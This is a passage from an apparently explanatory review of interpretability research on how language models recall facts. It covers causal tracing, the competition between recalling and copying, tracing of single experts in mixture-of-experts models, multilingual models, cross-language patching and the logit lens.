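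Llama-3.1-70B could help test this because it has 80 layers. A site at a constant relative depth of 0.35 would be at layer 28, one at 0.20 would be at layer 16, and one at a fixed layer number would be at a still lower relative depth. Schut and colleagues describe the subject site only as "mid-layer", which is too vague to decide between these possibilities.

### Recalling a fact or copying a falsehood

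Larger models may also differ at the late site, where attention selects the answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall "Apple" or copy "Google" from the first sentence.

They used the logit lens, which projects hidden states onto the vocabulary, to see which answer was ahead at each layer. Geva and colleagues had also used this method. They also changed how strongly individual attention heads attend to the copied word. They concluded that attention contributes more to the outcome than the MLPs do, and that a few heads largely determine it.

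Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. They first had to filter the prompts again. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model completes its prompts correctly without the false statement, but GPT-2 Small did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia for 9,137 of its 10,000. The new filtering gave them between 6,098 and 13,120 prompts per model.

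The main results held in both of the original models. In GPT-2 Small, a single layer's attention contributed at most about 1.3 to the gap between the two answers' logits, compared with about 0.7 for an MLP. Two late heads suppressed the copied word. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied those heads' attention to that word by five, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%.

There was less support for Ortu and colleagues' claim that the factual information is located at the subject's tokens. In Pythia, the signal for the true answer was strongest at the relation in the first sentence, especially its last token. In GPT-2 Small there was a signal at the subject, but it seems to come from the choice of prompts. More than half of the prompts were about cars or electronics and had a product's maker as the answer. Many of the product names begin with that answer, such as "Honda Aviator" and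 "Microsoft Office 2007". For prompts about arts and entertainment, the signal at the subject was weak.

This is compatible with the early site that causal tracing finds, because the logit lens detects an answer only once it is readable as an output word, and a state can be necessary for an answer even if the answer isn't readable in it. The prompts are a more serious concern. Ortu and colleagues took them from CounterFact, which also supplied the prompts for most of the causal traces in larger models. When the subject's name contains the answer, restoring the subject also restores the answer, which could make the early site look stronger than it is for facts that the model has to recall.

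Llama 3.1 8B showed the same competition between recalling and copying, but it started later. The logit lens showed practically no signal for either answer in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, then a slow rise until layer 20. Individual attention and MLP components contributed very little before about layer 23, a relative depth of 0.72. Pythia-6.9B also has 32 layers, but its signal began to rise at about layer 17. Llama's last layer added about half of the final logits of both answers, which Dotsinski and colleagues could not explain.

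Dotsinski and colleagues also found no small set of decisive heads in Llama. Only one head clearly favoured the copied word. Turning it off, or quintupling the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They suggest that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that the logit lens, which is less reliable in larger models, may fail to find the right ones.

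Another reproduction, *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), seems to conflict with this result. It reports that attention heads in larger models are more specialised and that their behaviour depends more on the category of the fact. The two results are compatible if each head handles only some categories. A head that matters for sports but not for companies would have a small average effect across all prompts, and changing it would alter few answers. To check this, researchers would have to identify the important heads separately for each category. Dotsinski and colleagues compared categories, but only in GPT-2 Small.

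### How routing hides the component that matters

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel MLPs in that place, called experts, and a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. The layer then adds up their outputs:

m(x) = Σ_e w_e(x) E_e(x), summed over the chosen experts

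Here x is the vector that enters the layer, E_e(x) is the output of expert e, and w_e(x) is the weight that the router gives that expert. Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has 128 in each layer and uses 8 for each token. Only about 3 billion of its about 30 billion parameters are active for any one token.

Causal tracing normally restores the whole output m(x), which doesn't show which expert was responsible. Corrupting the subject can also change which experts the router chooses. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and we measure only how far each one pushes the model towards the right answer:

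| Expert | Clean run | Corrupted run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 (not chosen) | 0.3 |
| C | 0 (not chosen) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Whole layer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Restoring the layer's output adds 0.5 whether expert A produced the entire difference alone or eight experts each contributed a little.

### Tracing single experts

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, separated these contributions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. They calculated each expert's contribution in the clean and corrupted runs by removing that expert from the layer's output while keeping the router's other choices and weights fixed. They then added the difference between the two contributions to the layer's output in the corrupted run. In the example above, testing expert A would mean adding 0.4.

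They made all these changes at the last prompt token, so the experiment provides evidence about the late site but not the early one. They added Gaussian noise to the subject and measured recovery by the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

For each model, they collected 256 CounterFact facts whose true and false answers were each a single token and on which the noise impaired the model enough. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and tested that choice on the other 128. They considered only experts that were active for at least half of the first 128, which kept them from choosing one that helped a lot on only one or two facts. They then compared the chosen expert with others that the router had selected for the same prompt in the same layer.

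| Result on the 128 test facts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 of 48 | 19 of 32 |
| Relative depth | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer's output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 in layer 44 alone accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Lu and colleagues compared it with an expert of similar router weight, scaling both contributions to the same size, and it still had an advantage of 0.188. The contribution was also specific to the fact, since the gain disappeared (−0.032) when they inserted the expert's contribution from a different fact.

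The effect is small compared with the damage from the noise, which lowered the logit difference by about 5.7 on average. Restoring the whole layer's output recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. Restoring expert 69 made the true answer more probable for 67% of the facts but never made it the model's top choice. Expert 69 was the most helpful active expert for only 53 of the 115 facts where it could be ranked.

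Expert 69 probably does not store one particular group of facts. The router chose it for 116 of the 128 test prompts, while an even distribution would give each expert about 8. The high count is partly due to the rule that the expert had to be active often. Its gains were largest when the answer was usually a place, with averages above 1.0 for relations such as a company's headquarters or the country where something is located, and close to zero for musical genres and playing positions. This is weak evidence because each relation had only 5 to 12 facts, but it would fit an expert that helps turn location information into a place name at the end of the prompt.

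In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse on average than the other active expert, but the joint gain from the two experts the router had selected was 0.303 higher than the average for eight randomly chosen pairs from the same layer. The choice of layer was also less clear, since layer 21 did slightly better than layer 19 on the test facts (0.496 against 0.457).

This result is surprising because Qwen3 sends each token to eight experts and Mixtral to only two. Lu and colleagues suggest that 128 small experts can take on narrower roles than 8 large ones. They point out that their study can't test this, because the models also differ in their tokenizers and training, and the filter selected different facts for each. They used one sample of noise per fact and had no dense model for comparison. They also searched for experts only in the layer they had chosen, so they would have missed a more important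 expert in another layer.

The relative depths of 0.92 and 0.59 aren't directly comparable with the 0.67 for the late site in GPT-2 XL, because that number is for attention, which Lu and colleagues didn't restore. Their result shows that the MLP part of a mixture-of-experts layer can contribute at the last prompt token, but not whether it contributes more than attention. To test the early site, they would have to repeat the expert-level restoration at the last subject token.

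### What transfers to closed models

Outside researchers can't trace the leading closed models of 2026, because the method requires reading and overwriting internal states, and companies generally sell access only to the outputs. Many companies also don't publish how many layers or experts their models have. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from open models that are probably much smaller.

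The finding that recall involves two positions is the safest one to extrapolate to a closed left-to-right transformer, because it follows mostly from the architecture and the trace of Llama-3.1-70B adds some empirical support. It is less certain how much of the recall happens at the end of the subject's name in such a model.

There is no good basis for extrapolating a layer range or a type of component to closed models. Both vary even among open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and no study in the comparison above separates MLPs from attention at the early site in a model larger than GPT-NeoX. If a closed model uses experts, knowing the right layer still wouldn't tell us whether one expert or a group matters, since results differed between Qwen3 and Mixtral.

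Most of these experiments also measured a single next word in models that had not been trained further for conversation. Dotsinski and colleagues caution against applying their results to models that have had such training. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they might recall a fact while writing the reasoning, then copy it into the answer. A trace that started at the final answer would find the copying but miss the earlier recall.

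## The two sites in multilingual models

Nearly all the traces described so far used English prompts, and most of the models were trained mainly on English text. Fierro and colleagues ran tracing and knockout experiments in eleven languages on three multilingual models. One model had the early MLP site, one had a version of it spread over many layers, and one lacked it, even for English.

XGLM-7.5B, a 32-layer model from Meta, lacks the site, while EuroLLM-9B, a 42-layer model from a group of European universities and companies, has it. Both are decoder-only models, like GPT, LLaMA and Qwen, and predict text from left to right. The third model, Google's mT5-xl, has 3.7 billion parameters and, unlike the other two, uses 24 layers to read the prompt and another 24 to write the answer.

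### Languages and facts

The facts came from mParaRel, a collection of Wikidata triples with sentence templates in 45 languages. A fact counted as known if a model gave the right object for at least one template. Models sometimes put an article or another filler word before the answer, so the researchers added those words to the prompt and traced the first token of the answer. They also removed prompts that contain the answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by", which may exaggerate the early site.

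| Language | In XGLM's training text | Facts XGLM completed | Facts mT5 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Spanish | Yes | 33.1% | 30.4% |
| Russian | Yes | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| Turkish | Yes | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Arabic | Yes | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Korean | Yes | 8.0% | 16.7% |
| Ukrainian | No | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| Japanese | Yes | 0.3% | 8.7% |
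| Hebrew | No | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| Persian | No | 0.2% | 10.6% |

XGLM completed only 6 facts in Japanese, 7 in Persian and 13 in Hebrew, so Fierro and colleagues left these languages out of their main analysis of XGLM.

XGLM was trained on some Japanese text, so its failure in Japanese probably has more to do with the prompts. A left-to-right model can only be tested on sentences that end with the answer. In Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Persian, the verb normally comes last, and a sentence that stops just before the object is often unnatural. mT5 can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, so the researchers could test it with every template. It completed 358 Japanese facts. The results for decoder-only models therefore come mostly from languages whose word order suits the test.

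### The early site

In XGLM, restoring the hidden state at the last subject token in the early layers recovered much of the answer's score, but restoring the MLP outputs there produced no early peak in any language. The claim about token position therefore holds in XGLM, but the claim that MLPs produce the early site does not. The hidden-state result is weaker evidence than it looks, because restoring a state near the bottom of the network mostly undoes the noise.

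The choice of measurement is unlikely to explain why the early MLP site is missing in XGLM. In the first version of the study, Fierro and colleagues restored ten of XGLM's layers at a time, almost a third of the network, and measured probability. In the revised version, they restored four at a time and measured logits. The site was missing from XGLM's results both times, but it appeared in EuroLLM's under the revised protocol.

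Within each model, MLPs and attention had their effects in about the same places in every language. Schut and colleagues traced facts about capital cities in larger models, in English and in translation, and also found the effects in similar layers across languages. This was true of both Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English.

Schut and colleagues note that the same name can have a different number of tokens in each language, so they had to align the traces approximately. They also note that models are more confident in some languages than in others, and that stronger noise is needed to disrupt the more confident answers. Both problems would tend to create differences between languages, so the similarity the researchers found is fairly convincing. But because they restored only whole hidden states, their traces can't show whether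 other multilingual models share XGLM's lack of an early MLP site.

### "Early" and "late" in an encoder-decoder model

mT5 processes a fact in two stages. Its encoder reads the whole sentence, with a marker in place of the missing object, and its decoder then writes the object. Attention in the encoder works in both directions, so the state at "Eiffel" can depend on "Tower" and on "is located in". The argument from reading order doesn't apply here. The model can identify the subject at any token of the name, and it can know the relation while it does so.

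Each decoder layer adds three outputs to the hidden state instead of two:

h(l) = h(l−1) + s(l) + c(l) + m(l)

Here s(l) is self-attention, which reads the decoder's own tokens, and m(l) is the MLP. The new term, c(l), is cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output for every token of the prompt. Information from the prompt can reach the answer only through cross-attention, which therefore does what late attention does in GPT-2 XL.

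All the decoder layers read the encoder's final output. "Early" therefore has to mean the encoder and "late" the decoder, and a layer's relative depth depends on which layers are counted. Layer 19 of the decoder is at 0.79 counting only the decoder, but at about 0.90 counting all 48 layers.

Fierro and colleagues found that MLPs at the first and last tokens of the subject's name affected the answer in every layer of mT5's encoder. In some languages the effect was stronger at the last token. A decoder-only model has to move information about the subject to the last prompt token partway up the network, whereas mT5's encoder can keep processing the subject until its final layer. This may be why the effect has no clear end. The encoder's attention runs in both directions, so the first token's state can represent the full name, which would explain why that token matters too.

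In the decoder, the late site appeared in cross-attention, as one would expect from the design.

### How the relation and the subject reach the answer

To trace how information flows, Fierro and colleagues repeated Geva and colleagues' knockout experiment, blocking attention from the last prompt token in about 18% of the layers at a time. For mT5, they blocked cross-attention from the last decoder token.

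XGLM uses the relation first and the subject later, as the GPT models do. Cutting the links to the non-subject words in the early and middle layers lowered the answer's probability by about 80%, and in some languages by nearly 100% in layers 5 to 10. Cutting the links to the subject had the largest effect around layer 25, at a relative depth of 0.78.

Knocking out the non-subject words has about twice as large an effect in XGLM as in GPT-2 XL, where it lowered the probability by about 40%. XGLM may depend more on the relation, but the prompts may also contribute to the difference. The GPT models perform worse without a prompt's first token. If XGLM does too, and more of the multilingual prompts start with a word outside the subject, then part of the effect attributed to the relation comes from losing the first token.

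Some languages don't follow the usual order. In Arabic and Korean, XGLM still relied heavily on the non-subject words up to the last layers, so the two stages overlapped. In Russian, blocking the subject in the early layers helped.

The order is much less clear in mT5. The decoder used the non-subject words in all its layers, and information about the subject arrived only after about layer 15. The last decoder token also depended on attention to itself or to the marker for the blank, which Fierro and colleagues think identifies the blank to fill. When they moved that token's state from one English prompt to another, the relation moved with it only in layers 15 to 21, about when the subject information arrived. Decoder-only models, by contrast, take in the relation first, and patches between languages suggest that they take in the output language afterwards.

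Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5 does not need to gather information in stages. In a decoder-only model, the states of earlier tokens change from layer to layer, so attention has to read each one at a layer where it contains the right information. In mT5, every decoder layer receives the same encoder output, so attention can read the information at any layer.

### Which component extracts the answer

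In GPT-2 XL, the late site comes mainly from attention. In the multilingual models, restoring MLP outputs at the last token also had a clear late effect, though its size depends on how the output is measured. When Fierro and colleagues measured probability in XGLM and mT5, the late MLPs had a smaller effect than attention.

The researchers studied this step more closely with the extraction rate, which builds on Geva and colleagues' check of whether the top word in a component's output is the model's final answer. For attention in layer l, the condition is:

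top word of E a(l) = top word of E h(L)

Here E is the embedding matrix, which converts a vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and h(L) is the last token's hidden state after the last layer. A component's extraction rate in a given layer is the share of prompts for which this happens there, so 300 out of 1,000 prompts in layer 25 would give a rate of 30%. These rates are not comparable with the 68.2% for attention in GPT-2 XL, because Geva and colleagues counted a prompt if the answer ranked first in any layer.

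In both decoder-only models, MLPs had higher extraction rates than attention in most languages, and in XGLM the MLP rates peaked around layer 25. The exception was English, where attention had the higher rate, as in GPT-2 XL. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, peaking at decoder layers 19 and 22. The MLPs usually contributed less, though they matched or exceeded cross-attention in Hebrew, Persian, Korean and Russian.

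A word can rank highest for a vector without affecting the model's answer, so the researchers also tested the measure. They took the state at the last token of "The capital of France is" and inserted it into the same layer of a run on "The language spoken in Germany is". From a certain layer on, the model answered "Berlin", so the inserted state already contained the relation, but the model still took the subject from the new prompt. When the state was inserted at higher layers, the model answered "Paris", so by then the state contained the answer itself. The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris" in the layers where the extraction rate for English peaks. If the state had contained the answer earlier in a form the measure couldn't read, "Paris" would have appeared sooner.

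The high rates for MLPs could still be misleading, because the MLP in each layer works on a hidden state that already includes the attention output. If attention has just added "Paris", an MLP that only strengthens that answer would also be counted as extracting it. To check this, Fierro and colleagues counted only the cases in which an MLP had extracted the answer and the attention before it had not. The curves looked much the same, and in XGLM the MLPs still had the higher peak at layer 25.

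This rules out simple copying, but attention and the MLP could still produce the answer together. Attention might bring in a mixture in which "Paris" ranks second, and the MLP might then raise it to first. The measure would attribute the answer to the MLP alone, even though it came from attention.

Late MLPs may help turn the answer into a word of the right language. This would explain the exception for English, since English prompts wouldn't require that step. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the logit lens on Llama-3.2-3B and found that, on prompts in other languages, the English answer started to rise in the ranking around layer 10, while the answer in the prompt's language emerged only in the last layers. In *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which covers Llama and Qwen, copying MLP outputs from a prompt in another language into the last layers suppressed the correct answer. This fits the explanation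 too, although neither study tested XGLM or EuroLLM. mT5 fits it less well, since cross-attention does most of the extraction in several languages besides English.

### Why XGLM might lack the early site

XGLM may lack the early MLP site because it looks up facts at the end of the prompt instead of at the subject. Its late MLPs extract answers at about the depth where the subject's information arrives. But EuroLLM has both active late MLPs and the early site. And in English, XGLM still lacks the early site even though it extracts answers mainly with attention.

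Fierro and colleagues don't identify a cause. In the first version of their paper, before they tested EuroLLM, they concluded that the early MLP site is specific to English-centric models. EuroLLM is a counterexample only if it doesn't count as English-centric, which is debatable. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the model's training text was English in the first and longest phase, and about a third after that.

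The details of XGLM come from Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*.

| | XGLM-7.5B | EuroLLM-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Early MLP site | No | Yes |
| Training languages | 30 | 35 |
| Training tokens | Up to 500 billion | About 4 trillion |
| Vocabulary | 250,000 | 128,000 |
| Layers | 32 | 42 |
| Design | Like GPT-3 | Newer, with grouped-query attention |

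The number of languages can't explain why XGLM lacks the early site, since EuroLLM was trained on more languages and has it. Architecture is also an unlikely explanation. XGLM has the same design as GPT-3 apart from a larger vocabulary, so it is closer to the GPT models than EuroLLM is. If departing from the GPT design removed the early site, EuroLLM would be more likely to lack it.

Tokenisation could matter, because a larger vocabulary splits names into fewer pieces. This leaves less to assemble at the end of a name, and a token's embedding may already contain a lot of information about the subject. But Martins and colleagues found that, in most languages, EuroLLM's tokeniser needs about as many tokens per word as three others with roughly 250,000 entries. They didn't include XGLM's tokeniser, which also has roughly 250,000 entries. When Choe and colleagues used one-token subjects, GPT-2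 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still had early MLP effects, so short names alone don't remove the early site.

The remaining explanation, training data, is the most plausible of the four, but it has no direct evidence. EuroLLM was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of English (half of 3.6 trillion, plus 32.5% of the remaining 440 billion), almost four times XGLM's total for all languages. Lin and colleagues also increased the share of smaller languages in XGLM's training data, which left less room for English. On eight English tasks without examples, XGLM scored 10.9% lower on average than a GPT-3 model of similar size. If each fact appears less often in any one language, a model might store it less neatly.

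However, the total amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-2.8b and Mamba-2.8b both had the early site after only 300 billion tokens. XGLM can also recall many English facts. It completed 1,812 of the 4,147 in the test, a slightly higher share than mT5.

XGLM's early MLPs could still store facts despite the missing peak. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest sets of layers that are enough to retrieve a fact at the subject. These sets often skipped layers, and most facts had more than one such set. For example, if XGLM needed layers 2, 9 and 15 for a fact, no window of four or even ten adjacent layers would include all three, and restoring any one window might have little effect. This would explain the contrast with EuroLLM only if XGLM spread its facts more widely than EuroLLM does.

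Severing the MLPs at the last subject token would test whether restored states in XGLM depend on those MLPs, even if the important layers are not adjacent. Tracing the smaller XGLM models would also help, since they were trained on the same text and use the same vocabulary. The 2.9-billion-parameter version has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL. If it also lacked the early site, depth would be an even less likely explanation, and training data or tokenisation a more likely one.

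## Facts shared across languages

Fierro et al. and Schut et al. both found that causal traces look much the same across languages, but this doesn't show that the languages share a stored fact. An MLP in layer 10 might have one set of weights that retrieves "Berlin" after "Germany" and a separate set that retrieves "Berlín" after "Alemania". The English and Spanish traces would then both peak at layer 10, even though the model had stored the fact twice.

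A multilingual model could store a separate copy of a fact for each language, store one copy that every language uses, or recall the fact in English and then translate the answer. Causal tracing compares each prompt only with a damaged version of itself, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test is to take a hidden state from the model's run on a prompt in one language and insert it into the run on a prompt in another.

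### Patching an English state into a Spanish prompt

Fierro and colleagues extended the patching test from the previous section to pairs of languages. They copied the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into the same layer of a second prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's answer. The patch left the hidden states of the second prompt's subject unchanged, so attention in later layers could still read them.

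Suppose the English prompt is "The capital of France is". The second prompt can differ from it in relation and subject, in language and subject, or in language and relation. The Spanish prompts below mean "The capital of Germany is" and "The official language of France is".

| Second prompt | Output | What the inserted state contained |
|---|---|---|
| The language spoken in Germany is | German | Neither the relation nor the answer |
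| The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the answer |
| The language spoken in Germany is | Paris | The answer |
| La capital de Alemania es | Berlín | Neither the output language nor the answer |
| La capital de Alemania es | Berlin | English as the output language, but not the answer |
| La capital de Alemania es | París | The answer, but not the output language |
| El idioma oficial de Francia es | francés | Neither the relation nor the output language |
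| El idioma oficial de Francia es | París | The relation, but not the output language |
| El idioma oficial de Francia es | French | English as the output language, but not the relation |

The accents matter here. Fierro and colleagues counted an output as belonging to one language only if the other language spells it differently.

If a model stored facts separately for each language, an English state should be of little use in a Spanish prompt, and a question about "Alemania" should rarely produce "Berlin". If the model found the answer before choosing the language, patching at some layers should produce "París" in the prompt about Germany. If it chose the language first, "Berlin" should appear in that prompt instead. If each relation were tied to a language, so that "the capital of" and "la capital de" were different instructions, "París" should not appear in the prompt about France's language.

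In the all-English test from the previous section, the output changed from "Berlin" to "Paris" at the layers where extraction peaks. The next table gives the results of the tests between languages. The column headings use the Spanish example, but the percentages cover all the facts tested in each language.

| Model and language | Germany prompt: "Berlin" | Germany prompt: "París" | France prompt: "París" | France prompt: "French" |
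|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, Spanish | 26.0% | 0.7% | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| XGLM, Russian | 51.4% | 2.2% | 64.8% | 4.1% |
| XGLM, Arabic | 39.5% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 1.9% |
| EuroLLM, Spanish | 34.2% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| EuroLLM, Russian | 63.5% | 4.6% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| EuroLLM, Arabic | 65.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| mT5, Spanish | 21.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| mT5, Russian | 36.1% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
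| mT5, Arabic | 31.9% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 7.5% |

In all three models and every language, the prompt about Germany gave "Berlin" more often than "París". The inserted state therefore specifies English as the output language before it contains the answer, and the model can use this to answer in English about a subject it read in Spanish. "Berlin" is most common at the layers where extraction begins, so the output language seems to enter just before the model extracts the answer.

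In XGLM and EuroLLM, the prompt about France's language often gave "París". This output has two possible explanations, because both prompts are about France. The model might have applied "capital" to "Francia", or the state might already have contained Paris, which the model then wrote in Spanish. The second explanation is unlikely, because the prompt about Germany rarely gave "París". So in these two decoder-only models, the relation reaches the last token before the output language does.

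The probability of the second prompt's own answer, such as "Berlín", supports this. When both prompts had the same relation, inserting the English state in the middle layers barely lowered this probability, and in some languages raised it. The English wording apparently gave these models a better representation of the relation than the prompt's own wording did. When the relations differed, this probability fell at much earlier layers for most languages.

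The order has two exceptions. In EuroLLM with Vietnamese, outputs like "French" were more common than outputs like "París" (8 of 100 against 4 of 102), and in XGLM with Ukrainian the two tied at 6 of 35. EuroLLM's training text left out Vietnamese and XGLM's left out Ukrainian, which may explain the exceptions, but the samples are tiny.

In mT5, the output language reaches the last decoder token in layers 15 to 19, at about the same time as the relation. Fierro and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether mT5 represents the two separately. Outputs like "French" outnumbered outputs like "París" in all ten languages, which hints that the language may arrive slightly earlier, though neither kind of output was common.

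### Function vectors

Just before extraction, the last token's state specifies an operation, such as "give the capital, in English", which the model applies to whatever subject the prompt contains. Researchers call this a function vector, a vector that makes a model perform a particular task when inserted into a different prompt. The term originally referred to the average output of certain attention heads, but Fierro and colleagues use it more loosely for the last token's whole hidden state.

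They conclude that the model's representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, but that extraction is not. This is good evidence against fully separate systems for each language. If the systems were fully separate, an English function vector would not work on the representation at "Alemania".

Patching shows that the languages share a format for the enriched subject, but it is weaker evidence that the model stores each fact once. Separate sets of weights for "Germany" and "Alemania" could write the same information about Berlin into the hidden state in the same format, and the English function vector would then work equally well on both. Editing a fact in one language and testing it in another comes closer to testing whether the languages share weights.

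### The logit lens

The competing account holds that multilingual models recall facts in English and translate them at the end. Most of the evidence for it comes from the logit lens, which reads an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one:

p(l) = softmax(W norm(h(l)))

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before its output, and W is the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

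Schut and colleagues used the logit lens on sentences that four models wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before the grammatical words "du" and "le". The English equivalent often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya it rarely did for articles and prepositions.

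Mandarin gives the clearest comparison because it shares no spellings with English. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of the Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The share falls as the number of main training languages rises, from one in Gemma to 23 in Aya. The number of languages can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral also used English more than Llama did for French and German, and both models were trained on plenty of text in those languages.

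*Paths Not Taken* applied the logit lens to factual recall, using 477 facts written in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21.3% of the prompts correctly. In the Japanese prompts it answered correctly, the English answer began to rise around layer 10 and was on average the top word at layer 21.

### Why the logit lens may favour English

An English word at the top of the ranking doesn't prove that the hidden state is in English. Suppose a state represents the idea of water and contains no information about language, and the output matrix gives "water" a score of 3.0 and "eau" a score of 2.8. The logit lens returns "water", but a small bias in the output matrix towards frequent English words is enough to produce that difference.

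Tokenisation probably adds to the bias. In the word list that Schut and colleagues compiled, 55 of 75 English words are a single token in Llama-3.1's vocabulary, compared with 17 of 64 German ones. The logit lens can show the whole word "water" because it is one token, but it can show only a fragment of a longer foreign word that is split into several tokens, and several unrelated words may begin with that fragment.

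In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states to test how much the choice of method matters. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to each layer's state to make it resemble the final state. For the third, which used no output words, they collected hidden states from text in each language, fitted a cluster to each language's states, and checked which cluster a new state most resembled.

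On open-ended questions, the logit lens gave English far more weight than the other two methods. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still showed high English probabilities at layers that the cluster method already assigned mainly to the prompt's language. The choice of method therefore matters a lot in the Llama family, where both Schut and colleagues and *Paths Not Taken* found English intermediates.

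But the tuned lens isn't neutral either. It learns to predict the final state, which is in the output language, so it may replace real English content with that language. A state can also lie close to the French cluster while the word most easily decoded from it is English. Bayazit and colleagues argue that the methods measure different properties and that none of them directly reveals an internal working language. Some English bias seems real, since it was stronger in Llama-2 than in the more multilingual Aya-23 and Apertus when measured with the same method.

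### Evidence from changing the hidden states

Interventions avoid the problem of reading words out of a state. Schut and colleagues tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the text towards a topic:

h(l) ← h(l) + γ v(l)

The number γ sets the strength of the push, and v(l) might be the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". When the model was writing in another language, vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the representations were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

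That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because models process English better than other languages, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a concept that all languages share. Steering also tests choices of topic, not stored facts.

Their other experiment did use facts. They mixed the hidden states of "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation, "De hoofdstad van Canada is":

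h = α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves from the English state to the Dutch one. Accuracy generally stayed between the accuracies of the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. If the languages stored the fact in incompatible forms, a half-and-half mixture should have produced nonsense. The result fits a model that has a shared fact and a separate component for the output language, much as Fierro and colleagues describe. The mixtures tended to give English answers.

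The remaining conflict is about order. Fierro and colleagues found that the output language enters before the answer, while the translation account puts the answer first and the change of language last. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) may resolve this. It patched the last prompt token in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, mainly on translation. Qian and Scherrer inserted states from runs where the model translated well into runs where it translated badly, and compared the effect of states from the same sentence with that of states from unrelated sentences.

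Between layers 15 and 16, patching began to switch the output to English, whether or not the inserted state came from the same sentence. From layer 17, only states from the same sentence improved the content. The model selected a specific language other than English at layer 24. On multiple-choice reading questions, inserting the state from a correctly answered version gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while a state from another question left accuracy near chance.

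The model seems to default to English before the content is determined, and another language replaces that default later. Fierro and colleagues always took the inserted state from an English prompt, so English was the only output language they saw enter before the answer. They may have detected this default rather than a general rule that language comes before the answer. Inserting states from Spanish prompts into English ones would test this. If the model then completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlín", the order would hold for Spanish too.

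Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they didn't test factual recall. Their result also weakens the translation account a little. If a model defaults early to English as its output language, English words could appear at the top of the logit lens even if the model retrieves the fact from a representation that all the languages share.

### Repairing failed recall in Llama-3.2-3B

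*Paths Not Taken* used the logit lens to sort the model's errors. In 21.7% of them, the right English answer was prominent around layer 21, but the model failed to produce it in the prompt's language. In the other 78.3%, the right answer didn't become prominent in either language, so most errors arose before any translation could begin. Since the model got 78.7% of prompts wrong, the two groups make up about 17% and 62% of all prompts.

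The translation failures aren't due to a lack of vocabulary. When the researchers gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it got 56.1% right. Translation and factual recall both used MLPs in layers 22 to 27, but the activity of individual neurons overlapped only partly (average cosine similarity 0.5). The researchers therefore averaged the hidden states over many translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference to the last token at layer 21 during recall. Among cases with a correct English answer in the middle layers, this raised the share with a correct final answer from 39.6% to 67.7%.

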